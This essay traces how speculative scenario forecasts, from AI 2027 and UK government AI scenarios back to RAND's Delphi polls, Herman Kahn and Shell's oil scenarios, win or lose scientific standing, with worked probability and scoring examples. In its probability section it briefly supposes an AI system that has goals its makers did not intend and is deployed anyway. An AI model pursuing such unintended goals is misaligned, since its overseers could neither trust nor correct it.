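# How speculative AI scenario forecasts gain or lose scientific legitimacy

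## What scenario forecasts are and how sociologists study scientific legitimacy

An AI scenario forecast is a timeline of how advanced artificial intelligence might develop, which its authors present as their best guess. It combines a story about companies, governments and turning points with numerical predictions and dates. Since the 1950s people have written comparable accounts of nuclear war, oil supply, population, climate and nanotechnology. Some entered government planning and the scientific literature, while scientists dismissed others as speculation. Predictive accuracy did not always explain this difference. Understanding it requires terms for the kinds of scenario, a theory of how scientists decide what counts as science, and some basic probability.

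### One claim, four readings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Readers can interpret this claim in at least four ways, each with a different test for whether it has failed.

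AI 2027 presents its scenario as a forecast, calling it the authors' best guess and stating that their "goal is predictive accuracy". A forecast with a single date fails if that date passes and the event has not happened. The scenario dates the superhuman coder to March 2027, but the authors later added that 2027 was only their single most likely year, and that their medians, the dates by which they put the chance at one half, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, so a miss in March 2027 would count little against his view. The authors' full forecast is a spread of probability across the years, which forecasters call an AI timeline, and one missed month is weak evidence against it.

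A projection is a more modest claim about what follows if stated assumptions hold, not about whether they will. The same authors make one using data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measured AIs by the coding tasks they could complete and how long those tasks would take a person. That length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. If the trend keeps speeding up, the authors write, AIs could by March 2027 succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that would take a skilled person years. A slowdown would not prove this projection wrong, because it assumes that the trend keeps speeding up. The projection does fail if the working behind it is wrong, and some of it was. In December 2025 the authors replaced their graph of the trend after finding a mistake in how they had generated the original curve.

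They also write that they are "depicting one of many possible futures", which is closer to the language of exploratory scenario sets. These sets present several contrasting scenarios for testing plans, usually without probabilities. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, is a purer example. It offers civil servants five futures, ranging from one in which AI progress slows to one in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The office did not estimate how likely each future was, and it assumed no policy response from the UK government so that departments could try out their own. A missed date would not discredit such a set, but the set fails if events take a course that none of its scenarios prepared readers for, or if no one changes their plans after reading it.

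A normative scenario shows a future its authors recommend and how to reach it. *AI 2027* is not meant as advice, according to its authors, though some readers will take it that way because the company slows down in the happier of its two endings. A year later the same team, the AI Futures Project, wrote a normative scenario, *AI 2040*, which they call "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) from 2030 to 2040. The plan fails if following its steps would not lead to the goal or if the goal is not worth reaching, but governments ignoring the plan would not refute it.

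These distinctions predate the AI debate. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by whether the user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. It also acknowledges that one study can contain several types, and that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn would not have called anything predictive a "scenario". In practice, readers switch between the types without noticing. The Star's column *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) uses "forecast" in the headline and "detailed fictional scenario" in the text. The news site Semafor described *AI 2027* as a prediction of what will happen if AI progress continues unchecked, which makes a best guess sound somewhat more like a projection.

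Specialists also confuse scenarios and projections with predictions, even where an official body has defined the terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, states in its *Annex I Glossary* that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts" and reserves "prediction" for an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do. Yet when Bray (2013), in *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, surveyed climate scientists, about 28% associated the word "projection" with the most probable outcome, compared with 29% five years earlier. About 35% of those with five years' experience or less thought that scientists running a scenario through a climate model were making a prediction, compared with 15% of those with more than fifteen years.

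Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, argues that authors have the same obligations to readers whichever label they use, and that renaming a failed forecast a projection does not excuse its failure. In the discussion under Bray's article, the atmospheric scientist Roger Pielke Sr. made the point more carefully. He argued that a projection is a "what if" prediction, so once we know the actual emissions, we can run the model with them and see how well it does. Hans von Storch, Bray's co-author on the first survey, replied that describing a possible outcome and describing a probable one are different tasks, and that agreed words for them are useful. Both views can be right. The label should determine which test applies, but it should not let an author choose the test after seeing the result.

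### Boundary work

Being called science brings a field money, jobs and an audience. Scholars long tried to define what makes work scientific. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific theory must be one that evidence could refute, and the sociologist Robert Merton pointed to norms such as organised scepticism. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn thought these attempts had failed, but noticed that people still separate science from non-science every day. Funding agencies fund some physicists but no psychics, and editors reject manuscripts as unscientific. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) therefore studied how scientists draw this line in public. He defined boundary work as scientists' "attribution of selected characteristics to the institution of science" to mark some other intellectual activity as non-science.

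One of his three cases was John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public money and university places for science. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when his rival was the Church, and as theoretical and pure when his rivals were engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs the public thought owed little to professors. To defend pure science, he asked what practical value Homer's *Iliad* had.

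In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, anatomists fought to keep phrenology, the doctrine that bumps on the skull reveal character, out of science. They accused its champion George Combe of having religious ambitions, proposing theories too vague to refute and bypassing experts to appeal to the public. The philosopher William Hamilton experimentally tested one of Combe's claims, about the size of the cerebellum in men and women, and found the opposite. Combe answered that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an "exact" one. A forecaster who recasts a missed date as an illustration makes a similar defence. The anatomists won, and Combe never got the university chair he sought or a phrenology section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Respectable physiological psychology still absorbed some phrenological ideas, without accepting Combe. His case is a precedent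 for that of the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who lost his place in nanotechnology two centuries later.

The last case is a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences. Officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict scientific publishing because they feared the Soviet military was benefiting from it. The Academy's panel answered that university research produces basic knowledge rather than instructions for building hardware, so universities were not the source of the leak. But it also told legislators that America's technological lead depended on this research, and hinted that the research deserved more funding.

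From these cases Gieryn concluded that scientists draw boundaries for three purposes: to expand their authority into territory that others hold, as Tyndall did; to exclude rivals who also claim to be scientific, as the anatomists did; and to protect their autonomy from outside control, as the Academy did. Scientists describe science as empirical when they contrast it with religion and as theoretical when they contrast it with engineering. Gieryn did not think this was dishonest, because science is both, and speakers emphasize the side that serves them. His later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, moved the question further from the laboratory, to the courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms where people decide whom to believe.

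The theory suggests what to watch for in disputes over AI scenarios. Critics might call a scenario fiction in one dispute and a failed forecast in another, and its authors might stress their numbers to researchers and their storytelling to the public. But the theory explains why some people are believed, not whether they are right. Hamilton's measurements bear on whether phrenology was true, but Gieryn treats them as a way to compete for authority, and he could have told much the same story had the anatomists been wrong about the brain. So showing that a scenario's critics are doing boundary work does not vindicate the scenario, because their objections can serve their careers and still be correct.

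### Being believed and being right

A scenario forecast is legitimate when some audience accepts it as knowledge worth citing, funding or acting on, and accurate when it matches what happens. In a recommendation printed with *AI 2027*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that nobody has a crystal ball, but that such work can help people notice important questions. He thus recommended the scenario as worth reading without endorsing its dates.

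Legitimacy also depends on the audience. Phrenology was false and had no standing among Edinburgh's anatomists, but Combe still successfully lobbied politicians for rehabilitation programmes in prisons. He argued that prisoners should train for work suited to their innate capacities, which a phrenologist would identify by feeling their heads.

The gap between the two audiences persists because researchers ask how an author reached a figure and whether anyone can check it, while policymakers have to decide before the outcome is known. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of human-level AI, advises using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of treating them as point estimates, which shifts attention from accuracy to preparation. The Government Office for Science already treats preparation as the standard, and reports that departments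 across government have used its earlier AI scenarios. This standard is reasonable for people who must plan, but it is easier to meet than accuracy because there is no obvious record when a scenario prepares people badly.

### The arithmetic of a long story

Judging accuracy takes two pieces of arithmetic. One concerns stories with many steps. By the conjunction rule, two things happening together can never be more probable than either of them alone. Suppose a scenario has five steps: AI automates coding; this greatly speeds up AI research; the faster research produces superintelligence within a year; the system has goals its makers did not intend; the company deploys it anyway. Give each step a generous 80%, purely for illustration. The chance of the whole sequence is

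0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33, or 33%.

A story in which every step is likely is, as a whole, likelier to be wrong than right.

Multiplying five 80% probabilities to get 33% is valid only if each is conditional, meaning that it is the chance of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. If the five figures are instead estimated separately, the chance that all five events happen could be anywhere from zero, if no two ever fail together, to 80%, if they always happen or fail together. Critics can therefore make almost any scenario look absurd by multiplying many unconditional guesses. The 33% also applies only to this particular sequence of steps. Other sequences may lead to the same outcome, so the outcome is at least as probable as the scenario, and often much more probable.

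People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 psychologists tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though the two events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Professional experience with forecasting did not prevent the error. The invasion supplies a cause for the suspension, which makes it easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for likelihood.

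Scenario writers know that adding detail makes a forecast less likely to be true. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged this but said that specific statements are worth making even when each is improbable. He recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs acquire in the story. On that estimate, the full narrative can be at most 20% likely, and its other uncertain details lower the probability further.

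A scenario that always picks the most likely next event will be too tame. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. In any given month, the most likely outcome is that nothing wild happens, but the chance of at least one wild event over three years is about 67%. Lifland suspected that *AI 2027* had erred on the tame side, and that adding more wild events would have given critics more to mock.

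The other calculation scores forecasts once the outcomes are known. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the statements they give an 80% probability come true, and likewise for other probabilities. The Brier score for each statement is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, three forecasters might each assign a single probability to all five statements in a set, four of which come true.

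| Probability given to each statement | Score for each true statement | Score for the false statement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The forecaster who said 80% is perfectly calibrated and beats both the overconfident forecaster and the noncommittal one. But calibration isn't all that matters. Someone who could tell which statement was weak, and gave 90% to the four true statements and 30% to the false one, would do better still, with an average of 0.026.

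Scoring a scenario this way is harder than scoring a list of questions. Somebody must first attach probabilities to its sentences and set resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether a prediction came true. People could easily disagree, for example, about whether an AI can do "any coding task the best engineer can do." A scenario's claims also depend on one another. If AI progress runs a year behind the scenario, dozens of dated claims will be wrong at once. Because those misses share a single cause, they are much weaker evidence about the forecaster than the same number of misses on unrelated questions.

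## Scenarios and expert polls at RAND, 1946–1974

Nuclear planners were among the first people to write scenarios professionally, because the war they had to plan for had never happened. Physicists could measure a bomb's blast and heat, and planners knew what single bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But no two nuclear-armed states had fought, so nobody knew whether leaders would stop after the first exchange or how quickly a bombed economy would recover, and combat experience no longer settled arguments. By a well-known account, Alain Enthoven, a civilian economist who moved from RAND to the Pentagon, told an Air Force general that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had.

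The US Army Air Forces founded RAND in 1946, and it gave civilian researchers a platform. According to a history of its work for the Air Force (RAND, 1996), its founding principles were that researchers would have ready access to decision-makers, protection from official doctrine, and as much freedom as possible to choose their subjects. Speculative work could therefore reach powerful people before it had any record of accuracy. RAND published a report on AGI forecasting as recently as 2026.

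Two RAND researchers, Herman Kahn and Olaf Helmer, became famous for their ways of working without data. Kahn wrote out imaginary wars in detail, and Helmer polled experts.

### Expert judgment as evidence

Helmer and Rescher (1959), in *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, made the philosophical case for polling experts. They argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure in an exact science, where the laws that explain the last eclipse also predict the next one. The two differ in the inexact sciences, among which they counted engineering, medicine and most social sciences. A good explanation must show why one thing happened and not another, while a prediction only has to show that one outcome is more probable than its rivals. People can know which outcome is more probable without being able to explain it, as when an experienced doctor senses that a patient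 will get worse before she can name the cause.

Helmer and Rescher concluded that forecasters could treat an expert's judgment as evidence in its own right in fields where the rules are loose and have exceptions, and where experts have a great deal of background knowledge that nobody has turned into laws. But the experts needed a record of successful predictions, and a better one than a layperson could achieve by, say, always forecasting dry weather in a desert. People can rely on an expert with such a record in the same way that they can rely on a thermometer without understanding it, provided somebody has checked it against known temperatures.

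Requiring experts to have a tested forecasting record is sensible, but long-range forecasters could not meet that condition. Doctors and weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right, so others can check their records. Nobody in 1959 had a record of forecasting technology thirty years ahead. Knowing a great deal about lasers does not show that a physicist can predict when future inventions will arrive. The argument for relying on experts supports using those whose forecasts have been tested, but leaves open whether to believe the rest.

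Gordon and Helmer (1964) later offered a more practical defence of expert polls in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They pointed out that governments already relied on intuition to plan weapons, schools and cities decades ahead, and argued that planners should therefore collect it systematically from recognised experts. On this view, a poll only has to be better than casual guesswork.

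### The Delphi method, round by round

Face-to-face committees can favour the loudest speaker, and members dislike backing down in front of colleagues. Around 1950, Helmer and others at RAND developed the Delphi method to avoid these problems. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) lists its three basic features: answers are anonymous, participants see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and the organisers express the group's opinion as a statistic. In an early trial, seven experts took the viewpoint of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360.

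Gordon and Helmer's study made the method famous. They approached about 150 people and received answers from 82, of whom 42 were RAND staff or consultants. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons, and sent each panel four questionnaires, about two months apart.

In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions that were urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The panel listed 49. In the second, members gave the probability that each invention would arrive in each of several periods. From these answers, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each member thought the invention had an even chance of arriving, then found the median year and the quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third, they announced a consensus on ten items and invited objections.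 They also selected 17 other items for further study and asked members with unusually early or late dates to explain their reasons. In the fourth, they circulated the majority view and the dissenters' reasons on the items still in dispute, and asked for new dates. The estimates for two items changed as follows.

| Round | Chemical control of heredity: median (middle half) | Personality-changing drugs: median (middle half) |
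|---|---|---|
| Second | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2050 (1984–2050) |
| Third | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1980–2033) |
| Fourth | 2000 (1990–2010) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

The experts may have been learning from one another, but the questions also changed. The drug item began as "popular use of personality control drugs" and ended as widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to change personality. Panel membership changed between rounds too, and Gordon and Helmer could only guess why the dates had moved. They first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked about a machine that could understand standard IQ tests and score above 150, and the median forecast eventually settled at 1990. This was much easier to check, but agreement on it did not resolve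 the original question.

The panels were right about some technologies and far too early on others:

| Development | Median date (middle half) | Achieved by 2000? |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide satellite communication | 1968 (1967–1970) | Yes, by 1969 |
| Effective, simple and cheap birth control | 1970 (1970–1983) | Yes |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 (1980–2000) | No |
| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | No |
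| Limited control of regional weather | 1990 (1987–2000) | No |
| General immunisation against bacterial and viral diseases | 1994 (1983–2000) | No |

Gordon and Helmer also combined the median dates into short portraits of the future. Their world of 1984 had common organ transplants and automated libraries, but also a permanent Moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. By 2000, people would have landed on Mars. The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000. Extending the growth rate of the time, roughly 2% a year, would have given about 6.4 billion. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so on this question the experts' adjustments made the forecast worse.

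The study openly reported how much the experts' estimates varied. On average, the middle half of their dates for an event spanned about as many years as lay between the study and the event's expected date. For an event expected in 2000, the range was roughly 1988 to 2024.

Gordon and Helmer also answered a logical objection about reflexivity, that a forecast can never be right if publishing it changes the outcome. Let *x* be the published probability of an event and *f(x)* its probability once people have read the forecast. To be consistent, a forecaster must publish a value for which *f(x)* = *x*. Suppose that alarming forecasts of war push governments to prevent it, so that *f(x)* = 0.6 − 0.5*x*. Publishing 60% would cut the real chance to 30%, but publishing 40% would leave it at exactly 40%. A value for which *f(x)* = *x* always exists if *f* has no sudden jumps. This resolves the logical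 paradox, but the practical difficulty remains because nobody knows what *f* is for a real war.

### RAND's own case against Delphi

By 1974 researchers had published hundreds of Delphi studies. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a RAND report for the Air Force, examined about 150 of them and recommended that governments, companies and other institutions stop using the method until experiments had validated it.

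Sackman argued that experts forecast little or no better than anyone else. In a Bell Canada study, 25 housewives and 26 specialists gave strikingly similar answers about future communication services in the home. Sackman's graduate students ranked Gordon and Helmer's automation and science items by expected date, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with the experts', where 1 would be perfect agreement. He admitted that the exercise was informal and that the students had seen about six more years of events. Both comparisons also measured only how closely the groups agreed, which doesn't show how accurate either group was.

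The studies that measured accuracy were less damning than Sackman suggested. In a 1950 experiment, better-informed people got 56% of short-term predictions right and less-informed people 50%, a difference that chance could explain. In a 1966 study of economic forecasts, the more experienced group was more accurate in 20 comparisons and the less experienced group in 10, with two ties. Chance would produce a result this lopsided about one time in ten. Sackman also cited a study of professional forecasts of US national output from 1953 to 1963. The average error was $10 billion, compared with $12 billion for simply assuming that the previous year's increase would repeat. These results suggest that experts had a small advantage, which only weakly supports Helmer and Rescher's condition, even over short periods with good data.

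His criticism of Delphi's consensus was stronger. He compared it to a 1930s experiment in which people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that seemed to drift. People who heard one another's estimates of the movement soon converged on a shared figure. In another experiment, people predicted the membership of the US Communist Party in 1936. When they had no information, the middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. People who saw the true figures for earlier years guessed between 33,000 and 38,000, while those who saw figures five times too large guessed between 160,000 and 180,000. False information produced agreement almost as well as true information did. A Delphi median has less authority than official statistics, so it may influence people less, but a narrowing range still cannot show that a group is approaching the truth.

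Sackman also thought that panellists answered too fast. When he took part in a Delphi study, he answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds each. Many questions were also too vague to score. Asked when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace, one expert might think of printed books and another of home computers. And no one was responsible for a bad forecast, because the director only reported the panel's views, the panellists were anonymous and the client had followed expert advice. Sackman noted that in 1952 a Delphi panel of seven had converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the next president, but Dwight Eisenhower won the election.

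Delphi's defenders had several answers. Gordon and Helmer had conceded in 1964 that their panels were unstable, their questions often ambiguous and their respondents unevenly qualified, but argued that less systematic uses of expert opinion suffered more from these faults. Others told Sackman that Delphi was a tool and did not need a new experiment each time someone used it. He replied that this might be true of a voltmeter but not of a questionnaire, whose results depend on how people administer it. Joseph Coates, reviewing Sackman's report in 1975, wrote that Sackman had missed the point because Delphi was a way of reaching considered judgments, not gathering data. Peter Goldschmidt objected that Sackman had blamed the method for the faults of badly run studies. *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting* (1977) acknowledges some disenchantment with such work but argues that even inaccurate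 forecasts are useful if they help planners tell genuine uncertainty from avoidable uncertainty.

These are reasonable defences of Delphi as a way to collect and compare opinions, but they give no reason to trust the dates it forecasts. Institutions kept using it anyway. Khodyakov (2023) calls Delphi best practice for quantifying the results of group elicitation, and notes that people often use expert consensus when there is no empirical evidence.

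### Herman Kahn and his critics

Kahn, a physicist by training, became far better known than Helmer. His 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War* argued that such a war was possible and that a well-prepared country could survive it. The book worked through a series of imaginary conflicts, numbered up to World War VIII, each fought with the weapons of its date. Kahn regarded scenarios as artificial case histories that could draw attention to the points where leaders would have to make decisions.

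Herman Kahn's standing owed much to his patrons. He worked for the Air Force at RAND and continued to consult for the Department of Defense after co-founding the Hudson Institute in 1961. He was also a famous lecturer, and *On Thermonuclear War* grew out of long briefings, full of charts and jokes, that he gave to officers, officials and academics. The book also offered numerical estimates. One table listed possible American deaths alongside the time the economy would need to recover, including one year for 2 million dead, ten years for 20 million and a hundred years for 160 million.

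Herman Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) drew both admiring and hostile reviews. In *Scientific American* in 1961, the mathematician James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder" and wondered whether Kahn really existed. This was boundary work in Gieryn's sense, since Newman, writing in a leading science magazine, treated the book as something no serious person could have written. Kahn answered his critics in *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962), arguing that refusing to study nuclear war would not make it less likely.

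Critics objected to both Kahn's figures and his tone. No country had ever lost 20 million people in a nuclear attack, so no data could have shown that recovery would take ten years. Kahn could argue without exact figures that 2 million deaths and 160 million deaths are very different outcomes, and that planning might affect which one occurs. But he needed at least roughly correct figures to show that particular shelters or weapons were worth their cost. The moral objection to his tone was that calm talk of acceptable losses could make leaders more willing to risk war. This could be true even if all his figures were correct.

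In the mid-1960s Kahn turned to the long-term future. Magazines were already presenting such work as a new profession. Time's *The Futurists* described Kahn's "scenario writing" and RAND's Delphi method to a general audience, though it portrayed such methods as rather arcane. In 1967 Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which drew on five years of work at Hudson. Kahn's biographer later called it the fundamental text of futurology. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook 2017) recounts that by the end of 1969 Hudson was also studying the future for corporations.

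### Scoring *The Year 2000*

The book listed a hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with experience across industry and academia to rate each item from 1 to 5. Predictions that had come true scored 1 if they were remarkable and 2 if they were good. A 3 meant the prediction might still happen, and a 4 or 5 meant it was wrong or absurd. About 45 of the hundred items averaged 2 or lower and were counted as accurate.

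Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct. The figure was below about 50% in each of the eight other fields, which included health, materials, defence, aerospace and the environment. The best-rated predictions included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

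The overall figure depends heavily on the judges and the scoring rule. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they thought had come true. They agreed most on clearly worded items such as satellite broadcasting, and least on vague ones such as new techniques for keeping fit. Averaging the scores can also give odd results. If five judges give an item a 2 and three give it a 3, the average is 2.375 and the item fails, though most judges thought it had come true. If four give it a 1 and four give it a 3, the average is exactly 2 and it passes, though half thought it had not happened. The gap between computing and the other fields is large enough to remain despite considerable disagreement of this kind, but whether the overall rate was closer to 40% or 50% is much less certain.

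Whether 45% is a poor result depends on what Kahn and Wiener claimed. They wrote that their book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. But they also wrote that, for each item, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to arrive by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these opinions. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected 90–95 of the hundred items to come true. He points out that they gave odds of up to five to one in favour (about 83%) to a second list in the book, of "less likely" innovations, so the items on the first list should have been more probable than that.

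On this reading, if they gave each item a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more lenient reading, on which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. That would give a score of about 0.29, still worse than 0.25. Neither score measures how hard the questions were, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

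Albright attributed the forecasts' success in computing to trends already visible in 1967, namely steadily rising capabilities and falling costs. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, reached a similar view of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts. He wrote that extrapolating the historic pace of change from 1966 would have greatly overestimated progress in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it only in electronics. But the trend in electronics was a better guide to cheap computers and communications than to machine intelligence. Gordon and Helmer's automation panel could see the same trend, and still expected a machine with an IQ above 150 by 1990.

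## Shell and the spread of scenario planning in business, 1967–2017

Royal Dutch/Shell, the Anglo-Dutch oil company, was one of the corporations that funded the Hudson Institute's studies of the future. Its planners adapted Kahn's scenarios for a different use, and many other organisations then copied Shell. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, cite a US government report estimating that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed drew on Shell's process. Both authors once worked for Shell, as did many of the people who have told this history.

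### From forecasting to changing managers' minds

In 1965 Shell introduced Unified Planning Machinery, a computerised system that planned every stage from oil well to petrol station six years ahead, on the assumption that growth would continue. The same year, a planning chief told Ted Newland, a company veteran, to think about the future. By 1967 Shell was studying the year 2000, and it later asked a dozen of its larger companies and divisions to look fifteen years ahead. Pierre Wack, an economist at Shell's French company, tried out scenarios for that exercise. In 1971 he moved to London to lead a scenario team with Newland.

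Wack's French scenarios were a disappointment. They combined two uncertainties, whether France would open up its oil market and whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, into four possible futures. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that they suggested only obvious and conflicting strategies. In 1971 the London team wrote four global scenarios with different rates of growth, oil taxes and fuel use, and top managers could not see what to do with them either. The managers were used to uncertainty and regularly staked $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, but there they could use geology to reason about a well, and the scenarios gave them only a list of outcomes.

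Wack concluded that his real task was to change managers' mental picture of how the oil business worked. Newland put it more bluntly: "You are trying to manipulate people into being open-minded." Wack now judged a scenario by whether managers who had read it noticed things they would have missed and made different decisions, rather than by whether it came true, as a forecast is judged.

### The procedure, with oil as the example

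The planners first separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. Wack called the things bound to happen "predetermined elements" and illustrated them with monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, anyone who knows the river can predict which towns will flood over the next few days and in what order.

To find the predetermined elements in oil, the team asked what each country would want. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But that would earn the Saudis more than they could usefully spend, so they would do better to leave oil in the ground. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink in the later 1970s, and it would then gain more from higher prices than from higher output. The team concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and a great need for cash. American oil output had peaked,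 and Japan's demand for oil was growing by about 20% a year. A supply squeeze therefore looked predetermined, though its date, the size of the price rise and the reaction of governments remained uncertain.

The team then wrote six contrasting scenarios, in two families, and showed them to top managers in September 1972. In the A family, supplies ran short around 1975, when the producing countries were due to renegotiate their terms with the oil companies. In its three versions, private enterprise dealt with the shortage, governments stepped in, or nobody solved it. The B family described ways to avoid a shortage, mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that outcome. The "three miracles" scenario required huge oil finds everywhere, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no wars, accidents or surges in demand. Shell's exploration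 staff gave a 30% chance of finding enough oil in any one region. If there were three such regions and the finds were independent, the chance of success in all three would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under 3%.

The planners attached no probabilities to the scenarios, a choice that later divided climate scientists. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Newland and Wack knew that American scenario writers favoured probabilities and that French ones favoured desirable futures. They avoided both and asked only that a scenario be plausible. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) still insisted in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that scenarios were "not projections, predictions, or preferences". But when Shell issued three scenarios at a time, managers tended to take the middle one as the best guess, and from 1989 the planners usually wrote only two.

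Finally, Shell had its main refining and marketing companies test their strategies against two A scenarios, and then against a B scenario in which the world muddled through. In 1973 the team added "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early.

In a made-up example, a new refinery would earn $100 million if demand keeps growing and lose $150 million if supplies are disrupted, while not building it would earn nothing. Regret can guide the decision. It is the difference between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same future.

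| Choice | Regret if demand keeps growing | Regret if supplies are disrupted | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $0 | $150 million | $150 million |
| Do not build | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

A manager who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will decide not to build without using probabilities, so the decision is the same whether the chance of disruption is 5% or 95%. If *p* is that chance, building makes money on average when 100(1 − *p*) is greater than 150*p*, or when *p* is below 40%. At 5%, the cautious manager gives up a refinery worth $87.5 million on average. Managers don't need probabilities to choose a plan that does well in every scenario, but many large investments do well in only some.

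### What Shell knew and did before October 1973

Arab producers imposed their oil embargo in October 1973, about two years before the date in the A scenarios. If Wack's account is accurate, the team had correctly seen why producers would hold back oil but got the timing wrong. It had also made a forecast, despite its official doctrine. Wack wrote that the A family had emerged as "the most likely outcome", and he wrote "we knew it would happen" about the disruption foreseen in the 1973 scenarios.

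Scenario planning may deserve less credit than it usually gets for the insight that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. By Wack's own account, Shell's earlier studies of the year 2000 and of the next fifteen years had already found this. The new method was supposed to make managers act on that finding, and at first it mostly failed. Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the 1972 scenarios. In the more pointed 1973 versions, Shell's planners warned exploration managers that they would lose most of their concessions, and refiners that theirs would become a slow-growing industry. Wack thought these worked much better, but added that the embargo soon convinced any remaining doubters.

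It is harder to say what Shell did differently. Wack reported that Shell warned the governments of oil-importing countries, to little effect, and gave its national companies more freedom to respond, though it was already unusually decentralised. According to the magazine's introduction to his article, Shell also sold surplus oil in 1981, before prices collapsed, while its rivals were stockpiling. Wack gave no figures comparing Shell's losses or profits with those of its competitors. Even Wilkinson and Kupers, in their later book, called the evidence of a direct link between the scenarios and strategy "circumstantial, at best". In their article, they report that top managers largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s and that Shell nearly shut down the scenario operation at least three times.

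Fosbrook goes further and concludes that the scenarios played no specific role in anticipating the oil crises of 1973 and 1979. This is hard to reconcile with Wack's account of what he presented in September 1972. But Wack was writing thirteen years later, and Fosbrook points out that former Shell planners assembled the only public archive of the scenarios. The scenarios probably did describe roughly the kind of shock that occurred, but nobody has shown that they helped Shell come through it better.

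Shell may also have wanted scenarios to answer the claim that oil was a limited resource, as Andersson argues in *Ghost in a Shell* (2021). That claim came from OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, and from the Club of Rome, which had sponsored a famous report on the limits to growth. Shell's official history (2013), by contrast, recalls that Wack urged executives to give up the belief that the supply of oil was infinite. Both accounts can be true, because a company can warn its own managers about scarcity while showing the public a future of innovation and sustainable energy, much as Tyndall described science differently to churchmen and engineers.

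### Thought leaders or a teachable method

Fosbrook mainly argues that scenario planning won its standing in business through the personal authority of a few admired "thought leaders". The sociologist Max Weber called this kind of authority charismatic because it rests on followers' belief in someone's exceptional gifts. It differs from the authority of an impersonal method, which is supposed to work for anyone who follows the steps.

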